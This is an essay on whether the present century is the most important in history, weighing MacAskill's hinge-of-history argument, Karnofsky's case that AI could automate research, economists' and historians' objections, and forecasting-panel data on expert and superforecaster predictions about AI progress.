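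MacAskill thinks that even if civilisation collapsed, the survivors would very likely rebuild it. Farming began independently in several places, and people took only thousands of years to go from farming to industry. The survivors would also have fuel, since one American mine holds more recoverable coal than the world burned between 1770 and 1830. It is also unclear whether the danger is greatest now. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, compared with about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and people in every later century will know how to build more.

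### The next few thousand years

MacAskill regards fast growth as the strongest of these arguments. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are more likely to come across one while technology is advancing quickly. Someone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should therefore see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us.

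He replies that this doesn't favour our lifetimes. He believes the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but sees no strong reason to think they are alive now. Dividing the 10% equally among a hundred centuries gives 0.1% for each, the lowest figure in the range he gave in 2019.

However, the answer depends heavily on how long fast growth lasts, and 10,000 years is close to the maximum. MacAskill cites evidence that growth is already slowing and may stop by the end of the coming century as populations shrink. If fast growth ran only from 1800 to 2100, this century would be one of three fast-growing centuries, and its share of the 10% would be about 3%. A permanent slowdown of the kind Gordon describes would therefore make our time stand out more.

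MacAskill also argues that fast growth could make altruists less influential. Most people care mainly about their own lifetimes, so anyone willing to pay for projects that take centuries should find good ones that nobody else wants to fund. But such projects need stable conditions, and rapid change makes it almost impossible to plan that far ahead.

### Will later people have more influence?

MacAskill also argues that influentialness has risen over time, mainly because people have learned more and gained new opportunities. He expects both trends to continue, so if we pass our money on to later people, they should be able to do more good with it than we can.

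MacAskill compares us with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, that mice grew out of piles of straw and that a corpse would bleed if the murderer came near. The European knew nothing about the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes, and could have done nothing about it. He also saw slavery as natural and approved of cruelty to heretics, so he might have spent a charitable fortune on causes that we find useless or appalling. MacAskill concludes that the European should have left the money to us, and hopes that our descendants will be just as amazed at how much we got wrong.

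The comparison with 1970 is less clear. People already knew about nuclear weapons, but scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers did little serious work on the ethics of creating future people before Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. But altruists in 1970 could help to eradicate smallpox. The World Health Organization had begun an intensified eradication campaign in 1967, so in this case it is hard to share MacAskill's doubt that they could have identified such opportunities in advance.

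Parfit himself hoped for great moral progress, since he thought non-religious ethics was at a very early stage. MacAskill points out that this hope conflicts with the hinge claim. If later people will correct our moral mistakes, they should also make better use of our money.

But knowledge helps only if it arrives before the decision is made. Historians understand the outbreak of the First World War far better than anyone did in July 1914, but they can't prevent it. If extinction or a lock-in of values came this century, later wisdom would be too late or would never exist. MacAskill treats this possibility separately from influentialness, as a reason to be less patient.

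Mogensen questions whether there is a trend of rising influence at all. MacAskill shows at most that we are more influential than people in 1600, 1920 or 1970, and says little to show that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. Without such comparisons, the evidence supports only the claim that our own time stands out from the past, which also has a low prior probability under the self-sampling assumption.

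The argument also depends on whose beliefs count. MacAskill's definition uses our probabilities, and by those, belief in witches did not make the European less influential, since we can think of good uses for his money even if he couldn't. The argument works better with Mogensen's revision, which is based on what the man would have chosen if he had tried to do the most good.

Mogensen sees a deeper problem in the line between spending and investment. People in 1600 could affect us and we cannot affect them, so the claim that we have more influence is surprising. MacAskill can make it only because he treats much of what they could achieve through later generations as investment, which his definition of influentialness excludes. Suppose a merchant in 1600 had paid for a school of natural philosophy that helped to start modern science. If that was spending, his time offered one of the best opportunities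 in history, but if it was investment, it doesn't count towards the influentialness of 1600.

Even with a clear definition, the argument would have a gap. Suppose that spending and investing had always done equal amounts of good, and that both amounts had risen steadily. Spending would do more good in each century than in the last, but nobody would ever have had a reason to prefer investing. Mogensen notes that MacAskill does not seem to compare the two for the dates he discusses.

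### Giving now or later

An altruist must still decide whether to give money now or invest it and give later. At a 5% return, money grows 17,000-fold over 200 years, which favours waiting, but the world economy will probably have grown too. MacAskill calculates that if the return exceeds economic growth by one percentage point, the fund's share of the world economy will grow only sevenfold. That figure is more relevant if influence depends on outspending others, as it often does in politics, while the 17,000-fold figure is more relevant to buying something with a stable price, such as mosquito nets, if people still need them.

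The fund also has to survive. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that a government seizes it, its trustees abandon its purpose or humanity dies out. The fund then has a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. Its expected growth falls from 17,000-fold to about 2,300-fold, and its expected share of the world economy ends up slightly smaller than its share today.

MacAskill does not think altruists should save forever. Learning will eventually slow down, and every generation that waits has less of the future left to influence. He also counts recruiting other altruists, who can act later, as a form of saving. But a fund or movement built to last 200 years is of little use to someone who expects the decisive event within a few decades, so that person's choice between saving and acting now depends mostly on how likely the event is.

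## What is the case that AI makes this the most important century, and what do critics answer?

Past cases suggested a starting point of perhaps 10% or 20% for AI bringing a change on the scale of farming or industry this century. Karnofsky argues for a stronger claim with a higher probability, based on one particular thing AI might do. His own summary, *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes, comes down to five premises:

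1. This century people will probably build AI that can do nearly all the work of advancing science and technology. Karnofsky calls it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement.
2. Such AI would make invention and economic growth many times faster.
3. Humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events.
4. Whatever took over might spread through the galaxy and keep the same values for billions of years.
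5. People alive now can affect how this turns out.

The speed-up would come from a feedback loop that Karnofsky sees in most of economic history. More food supports more people, who have more ideas, which produce more food. In his illustration, eight people have eight ideas that each raise the food supply by half, which is enough to feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas. The loop stopped about two centuries ago, when greater wealth no longer led people to have more children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy could build more artificial researchers.

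Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, put the chance of AI of this kind at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If such AI arrives, he gives at least a 50% chance to one version of his claim, that humans lose their central place, and at least a 25% chance to the other, that a stable galaxy-wide civilisation follows. Multiplying these by the chance of such AI by 2100 gives at least 33% and 17%. His own summary figure is 15% to 30%. None of these numbers covers the last premise, which he calls a big "if".

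### The burden of proof

Karnofsky says an argument like MacAskill's was close to his own biggest reason for doubt. Counting centuries instead of people, he gets a prior between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 if humanity's future is about as long as its past, and below 1 in 10 million if civilisation lasts for billions of years.

He answers by narrowing the range of candidate centuries. People went from the first civilisations to computers and space probes in about 10,000 years, so he finds it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of beginning within the next 100. Either way, each century gets about a 1 in 1,000 chance. He admits this is roughly a hundred times too low for his conclusion. To get from 1 in 1,000 to between 15% and 30%, he needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430.

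Some of that could come from fast growth, which can continue for only about 80 more centuries. If the decisive step is sure to happen while growth is fast, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 80 chance of containing it, and the Bayes factor he needs falls to between 14 and 34. That is a large assumption, but it shows that the gap could be closed. The rest has to come from evidence about AI itself.

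Karnofsky also rejects the argument that people have repeatedly overhyped AI. A review of past AI forecasts, written for Open Philanthropy when he helped to run it, found that hopes of human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, the period of Herbert Simon's failed prediction. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. On this reading, there was one long false alarm about human-level AI, which is much weaker evidence against today's forecasts than a series of false alarms would be.

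Karnofsky's last reply is less convincing. He distrusts any rule of thumb that would reliably lead people in the actual most important century to conclude that they weren't in it. But a rule that is wrong in one century out of a thousand is very accurate. To reject it, he has to show that the single mistake would do more harm than all the false alarms the rule prevents. That depends on what people do when they believe they live in the most important century, and he asks them only to take actions that are good on almost any view and to be ready to do more later.

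### Why he thinks every future is strange

Karnofsky argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that his critics' views are strange too. Suppose someone agrees that people will eventually settle the galaxy but expects it to take 100,000 years. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, that view and Karnofsky's would be less than a pixel apart. We would still be among the first of a very large number of people, living in the brief period when the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated.

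A sceptic may think that neither humanity nor its machines will ever settle the galaxy. Settling other planets might be impossible, humanity might die out without leaving intelligent machines behind, or aliens might get there first. Karnofsky gives such possibilities more than a 50% chance in total, but he denies that anyone can be nearly certain of them, since that would take strange confidence about the limits of technology or the inevitability of extinction. Our position would be ordinary if the galaxy were already full, or if space travel looked hopeless. He would change his mind if astronomers found signs of intelligent life elsewhere, because whatever had stopped it from spreading would probably stop us too.

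This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the claim simply because it makes us special, but it doesn't single out the present century, so the case for this century depends on AI. If settlement starts at some point in the next 100,000 years, a thousand centuries are equally strange, and Karnofsky concedes that the slower timetable is less urgent for our generation.

### Can AI automate research this century?

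In 2021 Karnofsky based his forecast largely on comparisons of the computing power of AI systems and brains. No AI system then performed even 1% as much computation as a human brain. He expected that by 2100 people would be able to afford to train brain-sized systems on extremely difficult tasks, and perhaps to match all the computation done by every animal brain during evolution. AI researchers gave similar dates in a survey. Karnofsky warned that AI forecasting was not yet a real field and had no consensus like the one on climate change.

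Magnus Vinding replied that computer hardware was already improving more slowly and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, was ending. This was a reasonable objection at the time, but AI companies have since made up for slower chips by buying far more of them, and their systems have improved faster than most forecasters expected in 2021. Most of the serious disagreement is now about what such AI would do to the world.

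### Would automated research speed everything up?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that self-improving AI probably will not grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses humans. He thinks the prediction that it will is extraordinary and needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. He points out that people make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work, and that one slow step can hold up an entire process. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady improvement.

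Karnofsky's argument does not require AI that far surpasses humans, because an enormous number of artificial researchers as good as human ones would be enough. Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find still applies to this argument. The standard evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

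The same figures contain a partial answer, because chip density grew about five times as fast as the research effort behind it. If the researchers were programs running on those chips, their number would grow as fast as the chips improved. That is far faster than steady progress requires, so progress would accelerate. The figures for the American economy as a whole are much less favourable, because research effort had to grow about three times as fast as productivity just to sustain growth. The feedback loop would work there only if people invested heavily in building more AI, in addition to benefiting from better technology. Karnofsky replied to Vinding that the growth models he relies on already account for ideas getting harder to find.

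In *Weak point in “most important century”: full automation*, Karnofsky says a different problem is the weakest part of his case. AI might be able to automate only 99% of research. For example, it might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for a regulator's approval. The remaining 1% could then hold back everything else.

How much the tasks that AI can't speed up would limit progress depends on how long they take. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people took their usual time over the other 10%, the project would finish ten times as fast, enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. But if a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials in patients, reducing the time for everything else to zero would make development less than twice as fast.

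Karnofsky accepts the objection as stated and says he hasn't shown how AI would get around such delays. He replies that fully automating a few industries might be enough. AI that kept improving computers, solar panels, robots for mining and manufacturing, and space probes could produce explosive growth in energy and computing power while hospitals and courts kept working at their old speed. This answers the objection about regulators better than the one about experiments, because chip factories and robots also take time to build and test.

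Economists have studied the same problem for the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, shows that when tasks can't easily replace one another, the ones that are hard to improve limit growth. As machines make a task cheap, people spend less of their income on it, so improving it further adds less to total output. William Nordhaus looked for early signs of runaway growth in American data, such as a rapidly rising share of information technology in investment, and found most of them missing. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. But he left out AI that makes scientific discoveries, so his estimate hardly tests Karnofsky's premise.

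Other economic modelling gives Karnofsky more support. In a second 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible by 2100. His colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to the long history of world output, and it implied explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. These dates are unreliable because the model can't fully account for a change as sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

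The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case against rapid change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they separate inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. AI can speed up invention without much affecting the other three stages. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large effects of AI to take decades.

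Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant, so in a guide to the essay that September the two explained that they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that AI able to match people at practically everything would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about Karnofsky's first premise, that such AI is coming, and the essay is a weaker objection to claims about what would happen if it did.

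### Would the result last?

An enormous change this century might not be the last. One reader of Karnofsky's 2021 post asked how many revolutions as large as the Industrial Revolution might come between transformative AI and a stable galactic civilisation, and thought the answer could reduce the probability of a "most important century" tenfold. Another replied that later revolutions might well be as important, but that AI could make many of them happen this century.

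Karnofsky's stronger claim also needs value lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he asks why no emperor has permanently stopped his society from changing. Rulers die, new generations think differently, no government can watch everyone, and droughts and plagues disrupt plans. A society of digital people might remove all these causes of change. Its members need not age, and its government could monitor every event on the computers they ran on and restore a saved copy if anything important changed.

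Robin Hanson objects on his blog Overcoming Bias that rival societies would still compete, and that a government could be attacked however much control it had at home. Karnofsky replies that the first country with research-automating AI might gain the equivalent of centuries of technology in a few months, that great powers might divide the galaxy by treaty, or that settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He presents these only as possibilities. He adds that continued competition might itself have a predictable result, a galaxy full of beings who do little but work and fight for resources.

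He also argues that a society that has avoided lock-in can always choose it later, while a society that has chosen it can't go back. This is a reason to expect lock-in eventually, but it spreads the risk over every later century. With a 0.1% chance per century, lock-in becomes more likely than not within 700 centuries, and this century would add almost nothing to the total risk. Karnofsky needs the speed-up from AI to argue that lock-in could happen now. He says that most of what matters in his argument would hold even without lock-in, because this would still be humanity's last chance to shape the move to a world run by something other than humans.

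Thorstad raises a related difficulty in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 10%, this comes to 9v. If people removed all the risk this century but it returned in the next, the value would rise to 10v. At a risk of 1%, it would rise from 99v to 100v. Whatever the risk, a century of perfect safety adds only v, the value of one century. High risk today makes our actions astronomically important only if the risk soon falls and stays low, an assumption known as the time of perils. If the risk fell to 0.1% after this century, removing a 10% risk now would be worth 100v.

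Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk, such as settlement of other planets or growing wisdom. Karnofsky's digital civilisation, with its backups and extremely stable institutions, would provide another reason if it came about. In the argument, then, AI creates both the danger and the safe, enormous future that makes the danger matter so much. Anyone who accepts Thorstad's doubts about rapid AI progress has less reason to expect either.

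### What MacAskill believes now

In the paper that Mogensen answered, MacAskill called the hinge of history hypothesis "quite unlikely to be true". He took a very different tone five years after first publishing it, when he and Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (2025) that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking that AI systems do is growing hundreds of times faster. Once AI can do researchers' work, the growth of total research effort would depend mainly on the growth of AI.

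They list the "grand challenges" that would follow, including new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships supported by AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings who deserve moral consideration. The careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed MacAskill about the paper and headed one passage "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". According to its introduction, he now believes we are entering one of the most critical periods ever, in which decisions made over a few years could affect the world for millions of years.

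He has changed his mind about the evidence, but he doesn't seem to have withdrawn his argument for a low prior. The two positions are compatible, because someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 can reach 50% on evidence with a Bayes factor of about 1,000. "One of the most critical periods" is also a weaker claim than the one he attacked, that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live.

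His clearest revision is to his premise about waiting. In 2020 he thought we should usually pass resources on, because later people would know more and use them better. He and Moorhouse argue that the most obvious modern version of that advice, leaving hard problems to superintelligent AI once people have made it safe, often won't work. Some challenges will arrive before AI can solve them, some opportunities will close early, and some projects take so long that people have to start now. He had always allowed that a decision which can't wait is a reason for less patience, but he now expects more such decisions soon.

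William MacAskill still compares one time with another. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 paper he wrote with Mia Taylor, is listed on his page at Forethought, the research organisation he helped to found. As the title indicates, they doubt that effort necessarily does more good if it assumes advanced AI will arrive soon.

### Naming a revolution in advance

In May 2026 Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies building AI, asked in *Import AI 458* how to "get my mind right with living through the singularity". He treated the singularity as already under way, and described rival companies and countries developing AI at breakneck speed with too little attention to the danger to humanity.

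The historian Timothy Burke, in *The News*, objects to this kind of announcement. People named many great ruptures, such as the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, only when the change was well advanced. Historians then picked out the people and events that seemed to lead up to the change, including many people who had no thought of starting a new era, and left out whatever didn't fit. Burke thinks AI companies are doing this to the present. They describe the revolution as already accomplished and themselves as its rightful heirs, which attracts capital and leaves everyone else to adapt.

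Burke is right about the Renaissance, which got its modern name in the nineteenth century, and about the Industrial Revolution. But people recognised the French Revolution and the atomic bomb almost at once, so an early announcement doesn't show that a claim is false. Burke's argument gives good reason to discount the companies' confidence, since they would probably say the same whether or not they were right. It doesn't refute Karnofsky's premises, which don't depend on what the companies say about themselves. Burke would probably not object, since his main point is that nobody yet knows how things will turn out. His examples of people who misjudged where things were going include investors in whale oil and people who took the race to the Moon for the beginning of the space age.

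Ross Douthat (2026), in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, accepts the same uncertainty but takes the technology more seriously. He compares himself to a European in about 1500 who hears about the Americas only from explorers with good reason to exaggerate. Some people think AI resembles the internet, which he compares to Columbus finding a few profitable islands. Others expect something like the Industrial Revolution, which he compares to finding whole continents and new empires. The most extreme expect humans to merge with machines or be destroyed by them, and he likens these people to Ponce de León looking for the Fountain of Youth.

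The middle group was right about the Americas. Douthat says that nobody could have been sure of this in 1500, and that it doesn't show the middle group is right about AI. He also expects AI's importance to become clear much faster. His comparison conveys well what it is like not to know, but he tells it from the European side. His claim that the discovery left the fundamentals of human existence unchanged hardly fits the Aztecs.

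In *Against historic normalization*, Adam Tooze (2026) thinks people overlook such things because, when they are anxious, they turn to history and choose stories that secretly reassure them. People who warn of a new fascism know that the old one lost, and those who compare AI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, talk less about Hiroshima. As a result, people underestimate both the danger and the novelty of their situation. In an earlier essay, *What times are these*, Tooze describes feeling like "the mad uncle in the attic, crying fire" while sensible colleagues proposed remedies from the past.

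If Tooze is right, the reference classes behind a low base rate are suspect, but so are those behind a high one, such as farming and steam power. Novelty alone also doesn't make a period important. He overstates how comforting these comparisons are, since people who fear AI often cite the Spanish conquest or the species that humans have driven to extinction.

In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) shares some of Tooze's unease and calls it odd to use history to predict the effects of a technology that has never existed before. He responds by using more cases. Many commentators cite electricity, which took decades to raise productivity. Krugman adds the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies, and the boom from information technology, which faded after about ten years. These cases suggest that even a revolutionary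 invention need not keep growth high for long, which is a problem for Karnofsky's second premise unless AI can keep producing inventions by itself.

### Can anyone still affect the outcome?

In 2021 Karnofsky was unsure what people should do. He compared humanity to passengers on a plane speeding down a runway, and said he felt unqualified to give advice. By MacAskill's definition, not knowing what to do made the time less influential, however much was at stake. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he thought the situation had reversed. He listed 39 projects that people could start immediately, and described AI as possibly the most important event in human history. He now works at Anthropic, and has disclosed that his wife owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

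Burke's essay unexpectedly supports this premise. He accuses the companies of claiming that the revolution is already over, which would leave nothing to influence. He answers that people notice when others try to lay claim to the future in this way, and sometimes resist successfully.

Tooze is gloomier because of who pays for AI. The American government funded the Manhattan Project, and winding it down would not have caused a stock market crash. Private investors fund AI with enormous sums, much of it borrowed, so he thinks anyone trying to stop it faces far stronger financial pressure. If he is right, people who want a halt have less room to act than those working on Karnofsky's projects, many of which can go ahead whether or not anybody slows AI down.

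## Does self-importance inflate confidence about AI?

If AI does decide the future, the people who build it, warn about it or write about it will have played a part in the most important events in history, so they have a reason to want the claim to be true. DeBoer ends his essay with a long list of such people, including Harari, Yudkowsky, Alexander and Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI. He thinks they should ask themselves how far their view of the future reflects a need to live in important times, which he traces to a belief in their own importance or a wish for it.

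DeBoer offers no evidence that any of the people he lists feels this need. His list also includes Fukuyama, who thought the great contest of ideas was over. And deBoer calls the tendency to overrate one's own time nearly universal, in which case he has it too. The need can explain why he and Harari disagree only if it is stronger in believers than in sceptics.

### A pack in perfect order

MacAskill's more exact argument doesn't depend on anyone's vanity. He calls the hinge of history hypothesis "fishy" as well as unlikely, which is why he compared it to a pack of cards in perfect order. An unlikely claim is fishy if another explanation, not wildly improbable itself, would make the same evidence quite likely. Even if there is only a one in a million chance that the dealer opened a new pack and forgot to shuffle it, that is still vastly more likely than a real shuffle producing perfect order.

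The same kind of calculation works for somebody who seems to live at the hinge of history. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that her reasoning is sound, and that sound reasoners conclude they are among the most influential people only when they are. With MacAskill's prior for the next thousand years, she would reach that conclusion through sound reasoning in about 1 case in 100,000. If 10% of unsound reasoners also reach it, she would get there through unsound reasoning in 1% × 10%, or 1 case in 1,000. Unsound reasoning is then the likelier explanation by about 100 to 1, despite her initial confidence. She could still be right by luck, but reaching the conclusion would not be evidence that she was.

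The result depends heavily on the prior. For the claim that AI will bring a change on the scale of farming or industry this century, past cases suggested a prior of 10% or 20%. At 10%, with the other figures unchanged, sound reasoning becomes the more likely explanation by 99 to 1. But if there is a 30% chance that someone's reasoning is unsound, and half of all unsound reasoners reach this conclusion, bad reasoning is again more likely, by 15% to 7%. So MacAskill's argument is a serious problem for the boldest claim even if people reason well most of the time, but whether it is a serious problem for the claim about transformative AI depends on how common bad reasoning is.

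Besides salience bias, MacAskill names confirmation bias as a likely source of error, and counts himself and Parfit among the people prone to it. Both wanted the world to do much more to prevent human extinction. Convincing people with other priorities that the risk is high would help that cause even if the risk were low, so anyone who supports it, vain or not, may overstate the case without noticing.

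### How much a biased witness is worth

An outsider who hears somebody announce a turning point has to consider that the speaker might have announced one anyway. If a careful reasoner announces a turning point 90% of the time when there is one and 1% of the time when there isn't, the announcement has a Bayes factor of 90. If a biased reasoner announces one 90% of the time whether or not there is one, the announcement has a Bayes factor of 1 and is no evidence either way.

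If half of the speakers are biased, the group still announces a real turning point 90% of the time. When there isn't one, careful speakers announce one 1% of the time and biased speakers 90%, which averages to 45.5%. If listeners can't tell who is biased, an announcement has a Bayes factor of about 2 (90% ÷ 45.5%). It would raise a prior of 10% to only 18%, compared with 91% if the speaker were known to be careful.

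If even one in ten speakers is biased, the Bayes factor falls from 90 to about 9, because the biased speakers produce most of the false alarms. More speakers help only if they form their views independently. Ten independent announcements from the half-biased group would have a combined Bayes factor of about 900, but people who work on AI read the same papers and often know one another, so the tenth announcement adds much less than the first.

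Self-importance doesn't discredit evidence that outsiders can check. Szilard may have badly wanted to be the man who foresaw the atomic bomb, but other physicists could repeat the experiment in which he and Zinn found neutrons. The same goes for an AI system's score on a test that anyone can run. Bias can still affect which results people publish, so outsiders should also look for what an enthusiast has left out, though such omissions don't make the published results false.

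C. S. Lewis explained in 1941 why knowing someone's motive for a belief doesn't show whether it is true. If a man works out his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance, we can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking his sums, not by examining his psychology. His wish to be rich is relevant only if the sums are wrong, in which case it may explain the error.

It is therefore a fallacy to infer that AI won't matter from the fact that believers want to feel important. But it is reasonable to discount someone's word when it is the only evidence, as a bank does when a customer describes his finances but won't show his accounts. Arguments about AI usually combine evidence that readers can check with claims they have to take on trust. Anyone can examine Karnofsky's premises about research and economic growth, but his estimate of 15% to 30% also depends on how he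 weighed them, and there readers have to rely on his judgement. DeBoer mostly avoids the fallacy, since he questions believers' motives only after arguing separately about probability.

### What people with different stakes expect

If people exaggerate AI's importance because they want to matter, those with the most to gain if AI is important should predict the largest effects, and their predictions should turn out too high.

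The best data come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's monthly survey of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament on world politics. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky once helped to run, paid for part of the work.

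The panel rates AI on a scale invented by the American statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as farming, and level 10 a change as large as the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 31.5%. The first two rows below show the average expected level among people who answered this question in both years. The other rows show forecasts from several of the Institute's surveys.

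| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of AI's impact by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI reliably does software tasks that take an expert 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of US sales of new drugs from drugs found with AI, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
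| Chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which counted any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

The experts expect more from AI than the public does on every line, as they would if self-importance inflated their forecasts. But superforecasters have no professional reason to make AI seem important, and on three of the six lines they expect more from it, or expect it sooner, than the experts do. Among forecasts in the first three surveys that clearly implied more or less progress, superforecasters and experts did not differ significantly in 69%. Superforecasters predicted less progress in 26% and more in 4%. Between 2025 and 2026, superforecasters' average rating of AI's impact rose about twice as much as the experts', halving the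 gap between the two groups.

The Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) also compares the predictions of AI industry staff, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists. The four groups largely agreed, even though industry staff have a greater stake in AI than economists do. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the groups (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This suggests that self-importance does not inflate confidence, but the evidence is limited because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of the five leading AI companies. If those 20 exaggerated, the other 56 people's answers could have masked it.

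The heads of those companies have the largest stakes, and their predictions are bolder than those of the experts on the panel. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". That summer the experts gave a 32% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would even equal that of the Industrial Revolution or the printing press. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, far earlier than the median expert expected.

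Vanity is only one possible reason for company heads' confidence about AI. A reader commenting on the EA Forum article *The case for AGI by 2030* called them "outrageously motivated" to predict that powerful AI will arrive soon, because they are competing for investors. Company heads also see systems that nobody outside their companies has tried. Somebody who thought AI unimportant in 2015 is unlikely to have founded a company to build it, so the founders may have been confident before they had a stake in AI. The Institute also picked out bold statements for contrast, while the experts had to give careful probabilities.

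### How the forecasts have turned out

Comparing groups shows who expects more, but only results can show who exaggerates. In 2022 the Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted dangers to humanity and progress in related technologies. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

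Both groups underestimated AI progress. They had forecast how AI systems would do on three written tests and when one would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the specialists had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which the specialists had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%. The specialists, who had the larger stake in AI, had made the higher forecasts, and those forecasts were closer to the truth.

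The same tournament also gives reason to distrust specialists' optimism. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists predicted faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only in AI. This would be expected if specialists are generally too optimistic and AI happened to progress even faster than they hoped, though a handful of questions can't establish that explanation.

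Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. People who were accurate over three years didn't share any particular view about human extinction. So readers can't use a forecaster's record of predicting results on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do, to decide whose forecasts about the century to believe.

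The newer panel has also tended to underestimate progress. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, but earlier systems together had already solved three, so the advance was smaller than it looked.

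In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that the best AI system could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The record was then an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

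Older surveys of AI researchers show similar errors. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022 researchers thought AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python programs until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which the median forecast was right or fairly close on four benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

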